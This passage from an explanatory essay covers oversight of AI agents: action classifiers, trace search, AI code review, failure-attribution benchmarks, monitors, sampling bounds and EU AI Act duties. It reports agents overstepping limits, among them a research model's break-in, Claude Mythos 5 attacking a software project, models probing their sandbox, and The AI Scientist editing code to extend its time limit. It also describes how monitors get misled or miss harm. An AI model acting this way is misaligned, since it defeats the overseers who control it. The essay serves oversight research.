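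In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request), for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. More capable models may classify such cases more accurately, but sometimes only the user knows what they meant the request to cover.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct. A person would soon tire of answering every block. In auto mode, the agent gets the refusal first and usually finds another way to continue. Claude Code prompts the user only after three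 blocks in a row or 20 in total.

OpenAI has built a similar reviewer for Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can affect. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in the other three, so the user faced three requests instead of 720. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overreached. It doesn't examine what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

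### Searching a large set of traces

Screening handles one action at a time, but some problems become clear only across many runs. Docent, a tool from the AI oversight organisation Transluce, searches collections of traces for a behaviour that the user describes. One example in Transluce's documentation is "Cases where the agent repeatedly calls a missing utility". An AI assistant reads a sample of the traces and proposes a rubric, a detailed procedure for deciding whether a trace shows the behaviour. The user can refine the rubric before a language model applies it to the traces.

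Writing the rubric can be the hardest part. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, notes that even people struggle to agree on how to define sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. A written rubric at least gives outside experts something definite to criticise. The search still covers only behaviours that somebody, or the assistant reading the sample, has thought of.

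The number of traces that such a search flags can also be misleading, because the model that applies the rubric makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose it flags a share q of all traces, catches a share r of those that really show the behaviour, and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. The true share is then

(q − f) / (r − f).

People can estimate the model's detection rate (r) and false-positive rate (f) by labelling some traces themselves, which Docent supports. If the model flags 3% of traces, with r = 80% and f = 2%, then about 1.3% of traces actually contain the target behaviour, and roughly two-thirds of the flags are wrong.

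Transluce's *Search and clustering* now directs users to a plug-in for grouping the results, which has their own coding agent plan the analysis. This probably saves work, but it adds another AI system whose choices somebody may need to check.

### Reviewing finished code

OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of Codex and runs it on every pull request inside the company. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report that reviews were much better when the model had access to more evidence. When GPT-5 received only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. When it had the whole repository and could run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Special training improved its reviews further.

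The reviewer doesn't report everything that might be wrong, because checking a comment takes a person's time. Trębacz and colleagues want comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being right, checking it takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour. If catching the bug saves five hours, the comment saves 0.6 × 5 − 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.8 hours on average. If catching the bug saves only half an hour, the comment wastes 0.9 hours on average and the reviewer should leave it out. Developers are more likely to keep using a reviewer that follows this rule, but it may have found something suspicious even when it doesn't comment.

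Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version and 53% for those written by people. The comments therefore seem to be useful often, but these rates don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. In a separate test on bugs that people had already confirmed, the reviewer found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. The test couldn't include bugs that both people and the reviewer had overlooked.

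### Finding the step where a run went wrong

After a reviewer identifies a failed run, someone still has to find the mistake that caused the failure. Research on whether AI can do this usually starts from Who&When, the collection of failed runs mentioned earlier. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the earliest step in each run that, if corrected, would have led to success. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

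GPT-4o then tried to find the same steps. When it read the whole log at once, it correctly named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs. It was better at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake, but even then it was right in only 14.2% of runs. Accuracy was close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps.

Telling GPT-4o the correct answer to the original task always helped it name the responsible agent. It also raised the accuracy of the step-by-step method from 15.3% to 25.5% on short logs, but not on long ones. An AI reviewer can therefore benefit from facts outside the trace, much as a person can.

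Newer models do better on these runs. Claude matched the human label in 45% of the Who&When runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined. But later benchmarks use longer traces and somewhat different questions.

Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 traces as correct, neutral or wrong. A step that depends on an earlier error also counts as wrong until the agent corrects that error. The best of 20 models, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, but a model that called every step correct would have matched about 63%. Gemini found the first wrong step, or rightly found none, in 65.8% of traces. The researchers analysed two models' errors in detail, and both models called steps correct too readily, which is a serious fault in a reviewer. Human annotators didn't always agree either, and two of them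 gave the same label on 89.1% of steps.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied why long traces are hard to review. They had people mark every error in 50 failed traces, which came to 381 errors, or about 7.6 per trace. In each trace, one error was critical, meaning it was the earliest one responsible for the failure. Agents later repaired 61.9% of the others. A reviewer therefore has to find the errors and work out which ones mattered.

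Their method, TrajDebug, first searches each step for conflicts. It accepts an error only if it can quote both the mistaken passage and the instruction, earlier result or statement that the passage contradicts. It then checks whether the agent repaired each error and whether the error affected the outcome, and picks the most likely cause from those that still mattered. The quotations make a diagnosis easier for a person to check, but because TrajDebug requires them, it can't find an error that nothing in the trace contradicts, such as the missing item in the pizza order.

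TrajDebug found the exact step in 34.1% of traces on average across seven datasets, compared with 31.3% for the best model given a simple prompt. Two of the datasets came from Qi and colleagues' own benchmark, TrajErrBench.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the longest traces, taken from 1,140 failed runs. The paper's best method found the exact step in 24.1% of them. On a subset of 200 runs, the same method reached 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, so newer models helped only a little.

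| Benchmark | Traces | Average length | Best accuracy on the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, at publication | 184 | 22 steps | 14.2% |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 400 | 29 steps | 52.8% |
| TrajErrBench, programming | 86 | 120 steps | 24.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 steps | 24.1% |

Length seems to be part of the problem. In Qi and colleagues' comparison, TrajDebug stayed above 20% on long traces, while the other methods fell from 35–50% on short traces to below 15% on long ones. But longer traces also tend to come from different tasks. On LongRCA Bench, every method did worse on longer traces than on the shortest group, yet the best method improved from 18.6% to 23.6% between the two longest groups. Some decline is also inevitable because longer traces have more steps to choose from. A random guess is right 10% of the time in a trace of ten steps and less than 1%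 in a trace of 120.

The low scores also reflect disagreement about the right answer. When two people independently annotated the same LongRCA trace, they chose the same step in 40.3% of cases and came within five steps of each other in 50.3%. The annotators were computer science graduate students who knew that the run had failed. A model that scores 30% may therefore be closer to human performance than it appears. Even so, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) describes AI judges as costly and sometimes unreliable on long traces.

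An imperfect diagnosis can still be useful. When Qi and colleagues gave an agent TrajDebug's diagnosis and let it retry its failed tasks, its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Some of that gain may have come from the retry alone, since a second attempt at failed tasks can only raise the score. On new tasks, where the agent received only lessons from earlier failures, its success rate rose by 5.7 percentage points.

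### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

Adding reviewers helps less if they all miss the same errors. For two reviewers,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the second misses 80% of the errors that the first missed, together they miss 8%, so the second adds very little. The same reasoning applies to an agent and its reviewer. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer use the same underlying model, which could help explain why the reviewer finds fewer known bugs in Codex's code. Bugs in that code may also be harder to find.

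Reviewers can also share an error because they read the same misleading text. Claude Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the newer monitor that Anthropic tested, which begins with a check by Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it read the full trace, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The evidence it needed had also been in the full trace, and had been available to Mythos 5.

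Removing the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor flagged the internal research model's break-in, but Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the break-in if the model hadn't written about the harm. This may be because the harm is hard to see from the trace alone. It would make sense to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate a flag from either run.

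Auto mode never receives the agent's reasoning. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because its instructions allow legitimate security exercises. Auto mode brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If each action independently had a 7% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row would be very rare, and the agent would take nearly 300 actions on average to reach 20 blocks.

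Anthropic's live blocking monitors did reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. They stop a run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Whether a machine has connected to the internet doesn't depend on what the model writes about it. Such a monitor can also reveal operators' mistakes, such as their belief in this case that the machines were offline.

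This success deserves some caution, because Anthropic built the monitors after the first incidents and tested them on cases it already knew. The monitors also look only for unexpected internet access, so they would presumably have missed Mythos 5's attack on a public software project in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where the agents had permission to use the internet. Anthropic's misuse filters would also have stopped the three main incidents, but they would have done so within the first 7,000 tokens because the assigned task was itself a cyberattack. Blocking the whole exercise provides no evidence that a filter can tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one.

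### Who checks the AI reviewer?

If a second AI system checks the first, somebody still has to check the second. People can end this regress by inspecting a random sample of runs themselves. If a share p of all runs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen runs contain no faulty one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the fault rate after a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

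If people inspect a sample of 300 runs and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all runs are faulty. But 1% of 100,000 runs is 1,000 faulty runs. To lower that limit to 10, people would have to inspect about 30,000 runs and find no faults. Experts needed 45 minutes per run for the deep-research traces. At that rate, inspecting 300 runs takes 225 hours, and inspecting 30,000 would take one person more than a decade.

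The calculation assumes that people choose runs at random from the full set, including runs that are long or have missing records. It applies only to that set, and is a poor guide to later runs if the agent, its tools or its tasks have changed.

Above all, the bound assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only a share d of faulty runs, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n × d). The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 39% of silent defects. At that rate, finding no faults in a sample of 300 is consistent with up to about 2,500 bad runs in 100,000. If inspectors cannot recognise a kind of fault, even inspecting every run won't show them how common it is.

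An AI reviewer doesn't improve the bound by itself. Suppose it flags 2,000 of the 100,000 runs, people deal with those, and a sample of 300 from the remaining 98,000 is clean. Nearly 1,000 of those 98,000 could still be bad. The reviewer may have found almost every fault, but the sample is too small to show it.

People can get a much tighter bound if they also measure how many faults the reviewer misses. Suppose they check 300 unreviewed runs and find no faults, which implies that at most 1% of runs are faulty. They then plant 300 faults, and the reviewer catches them all. By the same formula, it misses at most 1% of such faults. At most 1% of 1% of runs, or 10 in 100,000, should then be faulty and get past the reviewer. This takes 600 cases instead of 30,000. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of failing, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

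Testing a reviewer with planted faults works only if it catches real faults as readily as planted ones, and people can only plant faults they can imagine. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Faults planted at that time would probably not have included the case that later misled its monitor.

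### More attention, or trust in another system?

Supporters of AI review see it mainly as a way for people to review more with limited attention. Schwettmann argues that oversight can keep pace with AI capabilities if developers train specialised agents on large amounts of safety data. A person can often check a specific finding faster than they could have found it. For example, a good code comment points to the line with the bug, and TrajDebug quotes the two passages that conflict.

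The opposing view is that AI review moves people's trust to another system they can't check. In a 2025 talk with the same title as the code-review article, Trębacz said the tricky part was to "leverage human oversight rather than shift it around". Some people at OpenAI had already begun to treat a clean review as proof that code was safe to deploy. Even a single comment can be hard to judge. Trębacz recalled thinking the AI reviewer was wrong about some old code, then needing an hour to discover that it was right. The experienced engineers OpenAI hired to grade comments also had difficulty when they didn't maintain the code.

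The first view applies better when the reviewer flags a problem than when it flags nothing. A person can check the flagged problem and reject the flag if it is wrong. After a clean review, they have no specific problem to check, so they have to trust the reviewer or repeat the review. The Codex reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud version had written by itself. For the other 64%, developers had only the absence of comments to go on unless they read or tested the code themselves.

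## When should a person step in, and what do they need to do it well?

When a monitor flags an error in the middle of a run, a person has to decide whether to stop the agent. Stopping delays the work, and the agent may be about to fix the error itself. Waiting may let the error spread or cause irreversible damage. Some errors could have been prevented by a clear instruction before the run, and others can wait for a check afterwards.

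### Checkpoints in a fly laboratory

The computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh visited turns ordinary research tasks into tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The team prepares the tasks, runs the agents and examines their outputs and traces afterwards, but doesn't watch the agents live. The fieldwork therefore provides better evidence about preparing and auditing a run than about monitoring one.

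Before a run, the team argued about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel (names are pseudonyms), who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task and leave the agent with nothing to do but assemble it.

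That worry applies mainly to people who are testing agents. A scientist who just wants the analysis done has no reason to hold back the method, but has to think of every important detail and write it down, which takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save. In a small experiment by Ryo, the lead researcher, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt than with the maximal one, but it used more tokens with the maximal prompt and so cost more.

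Users can also set limits before a run, such as which folders an agent may open or how long it may work. The agent must not be able to change these limits. Passi and Singh cite The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

One of Ryo's checks shows what useful monitoring during a run could look like. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (on the ground) or "swing" (in the air). This meant converting the leg's position in each video frame into a speed, smoothing out the noise, applying a cut-off to separate the two labels and leaving out periods when the fly wasn't walking. Ryo looked at a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if one line doesn't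 rise as the other falls, something has already gone wrong. Someone who knows flies can see this in seconds without reading the agent's log.

Some errors don't show up in the plot, though. Ryo described one that can occur when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one. If the agent ignores the difference, every label shifts by one frame, but the code runs, the legs still alternate and the plot looks plausible. A test file in which the leg lifts at a known frame would expose the shift, but somebody has to think of the risk first.

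Passi and Singh conclude that a live display should pick out the few signs that let a person recognise a failure while they can still act on it. A scrolling log of everything takes as much effort to read as a finished trace, and the agent keeps working while the person reads.

Auditing after the run caught the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group. Passi and Singh also list a flawed reference among the problems found through closer review, but they don't describe a case. Audits can be slow even for small tasks. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

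The fieldwork covers a few cases from one laboratory and gives no rates, so it can't show which checkpoint catches the most errors. But the single fly passed a check of the final numbers, and a one-frame shift would pass a check of the plot, which is a good reason not to rely on one checkpoint.

### How often agents recover without help

If agents fixed most of their own errors, many interruptions would waste time. Duan and colleagues studied whether agents do this, using 1,259 traces from two benchmarks. In one, agents used a browser and desktop programs, for instance to edit spreadsheets, and in the other they worked only on websites. Two AI models independently labelled the errors, and three researchers then checked every label. An error counted as corrected only if a later step showed that the agent had removed it or found a valid way around it.

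Agents corrected 725 of the 1,403 errors, usually quickly. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48 respectively. In one trace, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's website at step 8.

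Duan and colleagues also built ReCoF, a tool that predicts whether an agent will fix an error when the error occurs. It makes the prediction from the goal and up to five recent steps. They tested it on 238 errors from the desktop tasks.

| Model | Errors | Corrected by the agent | Accuracy of ReCoF | Accuracy of always predicting recovery | Uncorrected errors that ReCoF predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
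| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (desktop) | 588 | 45.6% | 73.8% | 55.8% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (desktop) | 343 | 65.9% | 76.5% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 (desktop) | 271 | 60.9% | 77.1% | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 (web) | 201 | 32.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

On the tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still corrected 64.4% of its errors, compared with 43.8% for the older Claude model. These are no longer leading models, and current ones may well recover more often. GPT-5's low rate doesn't show that it is worse at recovering, because it worked on different tasks with different software. The web traces also contained no screenshots, so the researchers may have been unable to confirm some recoveries.

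Correcting only some errors didn't seem to help agents finish their tasks. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they corrected every error, 20.6% when they corrected none and 18.0% when they corrected some. A reviewer who fixes one error out of several may therefore gain little, although easier tasks probably explain part of the difference.

ReCoF is useful but far from reliable. The published figures imply that, across the three models, errors remained uncorrected about 69% of the time when ReCoF predicted they would, and about 20% of the time when it predicted recovery. It missed about three in ten of the uncorrected errors. It also needs somebody to have found the error already, and finding it is often the hardest part. Nobody intervened in any of these runs, so the study doesn't show that acting on the predictions improves the result.

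### A rule for stopping an agent

A person should stop the agent when the expected harm of waiting exceeds the cost of interrupting:

p × (1 − r) × H > C.

Here p is the probability that the suspected error is real, and r is the probability that the agent will fix a real error before it does harm. H is the extra harm if the agent doesn't fix it in time, compared with stopping now. C is the harm from interrupting, which includes the reviewer's lost time, the agent's lost progress and any damage from halting halfway through a change.

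Suppose an agent has edited the wrong settings file in a project under version control, so anyone can restore the old version. The reviewer is sure that the edit is wrong, so p is 1. Interrupting the agent would take 10 minutes, and sorting out an uncorrected error at the end of the run would take 18. If the recovery rate is 54.8%, as it was across all the desktop tasks, the expected harm of waiting is 0.452 × 18 = 8.1 minutes. That is less than the 10 minutes an interruption would take, so the reviewer should wait.

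That answer can change after a few steps. At least half of the recoveries on desktop tasks took no more than two steps. If the agent hasn't fixed the file by then, the chance that it ever will is at most

0.274 / (0.274 + 0.452) ≈ 38%,

where 0.274 is half of the recovery rate. The expected harm of waiting is now at least 11.2 minutes, so the reviewer should step in. A prediction can also settle the matter at the start. If ReCoF predicts that the agent won't recover, the expected harm is about 12.4 minutes, and if it predicts recovery, about 3.6.

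Now suppose the agent is about to pay €5,000 into an account that doesn't match the supplier's file, and the bank can't recall the money. Even if the agent notices its mistake two steps later, it can't undo the payment, so r is close to 0 and the rule becomes p × H > C. If interrupting costs €10 of somebody's time, the reviewer should stop the payment whenever the chance of an error is above 10/5,000, or 0.2%. Suppliers do change banks, so perhaps nine in ten such mismatches are harmless, but the expected loss is still €500.

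By the same rule, checking every small payment isn't worthwhile. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong and nothing distinguishes it from the others. A €10 check that always finds the error is worthwhile only for payments above €10,000. If the reviewer catches only a quarter of the wrong payments, the threshold rises to €40,000, and approval fatigue may raise it further. It may be cheaper to make payments reversible, for example by holding them until the evening so that a program can compare the accounts with the supplier files.

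In practice, people have to guess these probabilities. The decision on the €5,000 payment is the same whether the chance of an error is 1% or 50%, but a slightly different guess reverses the decision on the settings file.

### Why short segments are easier to review

People can make review easier by dividing a run into short segments that each end in a result a reviewer can verify. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a version of this in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together. The reviewer can then judge related actions side by side instead of answering a request for each one.

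A run of 1,000 steps can be divided into 20 segments of 50. At 20 seconds a step, reading the whole run takes about five and a half hours, while reading one segment takes about 17 minutes. If the result was right after segment 7 and wrong after segment 8, the reviewer can start by reading only segment 8. Comparing steps only within segments also reduces the number of pairs from 499,500 to 24,500.

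These savings depend on a check that would reveal the error. In the order for 200 office chairs described earlier, the agent overlooked that supplier A's prices excluded tax. If the first segment ends with "A costs €90" and the reviewer only confirms that the price list shows €90, the mistake passes into every later segment. The reviewer will find it if the segment has to end with a total price including tax, confirmed by the supplier.

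Checks take time too, so segments can be too short. Suppose a check takes v minutes, errors that the agent won't fix occur at a rate of e per step, and every step that someone has to repeat costs w minutes. If each check reveals any error in its segment, an error means repeating half of the segment on average. With segments of L steps, the cost per step is

v/L + e × w × L/2,

which is lowest when

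L = √(2v / (e × w)).

If a check takes three minutes, the agent makes one uncorrected error per 200 steps, and each repeated step takes half a minute, the best interval between checks is about 49 steps. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, the best interval only roughly triples.

### How a correction reaches the agent

After a person finds an error, the correction still has to change what the agent does. Editing the plan works best before the agent has acted on the mistake. If the user adds "compare prices including tax" before the chair order begins, the agent has the instruction when it opens supplier A's price list, and none of its earlier work conflicts with that instruction.

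Answering a question from the agent is also well timed, because the agent has paused and needs the information for its next step. But the agent has to recognise that it doesn't know something before it can ask. In the chair order, it assumed €90 was the full cost, so it had no reason to ask about tax.

A person can also add a fact to the agent's context during the run, for instance by sending the message "A's prices exclude tax". This is quick and keeps the work done so far. But the agent's table still lists A's cost as €90, and the draft order still lists a saving of €2,000. The agent has to work out which results depended on the old figure and redo them.

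Restarting from a clean earlier state removes the false premise and everything the agent built on it. For the chair order, the person has to go back to before step 12, where the error began, rather than to step 480, where it first affected the comparison, and they lose the sound work in between. They also have to restore the files and databases, since the agents that Pakhomov and colleagues studied did worse when their history was clean but the wrong value was still in the grid. Restarting doesn't undo emails or payments that have already been sent. If the original prompt caused the error, the person has to change it too, or the new run will probably repeat the error.

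Giving an agent a new fact may not correct a false premise if the agent can reconcile the two, as Claude Mythos 5 did until it was told unambiguously that the internet was real. A fact can also lose its effect as the agent continues working. In Anthropic's replays (2026), most of that loss came after a single turn of the model's own activity following the reminder about scope, when the share of replays in which the model stopped fell from 90% to 55%.

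Those replays came from an unusual security exercise in which the model had to give up its plan to follow the correction. A message about tax will probably work better, because the agent can still finish its task. Still, it seems sensible to make a correction unambiguous, name the earlier results it cancels and say what the agent should do next. If the agent has already built a lot on the false premise, a restart may be safer, since fresh instances of Mythos 5 judged the same evidence much more accurately.

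### What a reviewer needs

The person who has to decide about the €5,000 payment needs to know how suppliers normally announce a change of bank, and has to see the account number before the money leaves. They also need a way to hold the payment, ten minutes to phone the supplier, and permission to leave the invoice unpaid until the next day. If any of these is missing, the payment may go out even though a person was in the loop.

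In the products that Passi and Singh observed, companies did more to let users intervene than to help them understand and observe the agent. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control" and pointed to permission requests and the ability to interrupt. But being able to interrupt an agent is of little use to someone who can't tell what it has done or when to step in.

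Better displays could help with some of this. Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. The right amount of detail depends on the reader. An expert on a high-stakes task may need the full record of actions, while a beginner may do better with alerts and short summaries.

Employers have to give reviewers time and authority. Passi and Singh want organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. They also want review to be part of a person's job, not added to a full workload. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers shouldn't personally gain from approving the work, and that employers should drop output targets that discourage careful checking. They suggest that several people take shifts on long runs. These proposals are reasonable, but neither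 publication measures how many more errors reviewers would catch with them.

### Legal duties and misplaced blame

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these needs into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to:

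- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement matters a lot for agents. If someone stops an agent after it has marked an invoice as paid but before it has sent the money, the interruption leaves the records wrong.

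The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These requirements do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that writes ordinary code or orders a pizza would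 normally fall outside Article 14.

Even where Article 14 applies, its effect depends largely on how authorities interpret it, because the Act requires overseers to have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't mention the time a reviewer needs, though the "support" in Article 26 might cover that. Being aware of automation bias doesn't guarantee that a person will resist it. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision.

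The most concrete duty is that an organisation using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

A more basic objection is that a reviewer who lacks knowledge, sight of the work, control, time or authority takes the blame for harm they couldn't have prevented. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a company asks one employee to sign off on four agents whose work would take 22 hours a day to read. The signature doesn't make harm less likely, but it gives the company someone to blame. It may even increase the risk if colleagues stop checking because they think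 someone already has.

The Act partly addresses this objection, since Article 14 places duties on the developer and Article 26 on the organisation that uses the system. Neither makes the reviewer responsible for providing the conditions of their own work, but an employer may still blame the reviewer internally. Passi and Singh also want organisations, before they adopt an agent, to secure access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment, so that they don't depend on the vendor's goodwill after a failure.

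Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors to measure reviewers' attention, and the results could also help assign blame fairly. If several competent reviewers miss most of the planted errors under the same workload and with the same display, the employer has good reason to change those conditions before disciplining the person who missed a real error.
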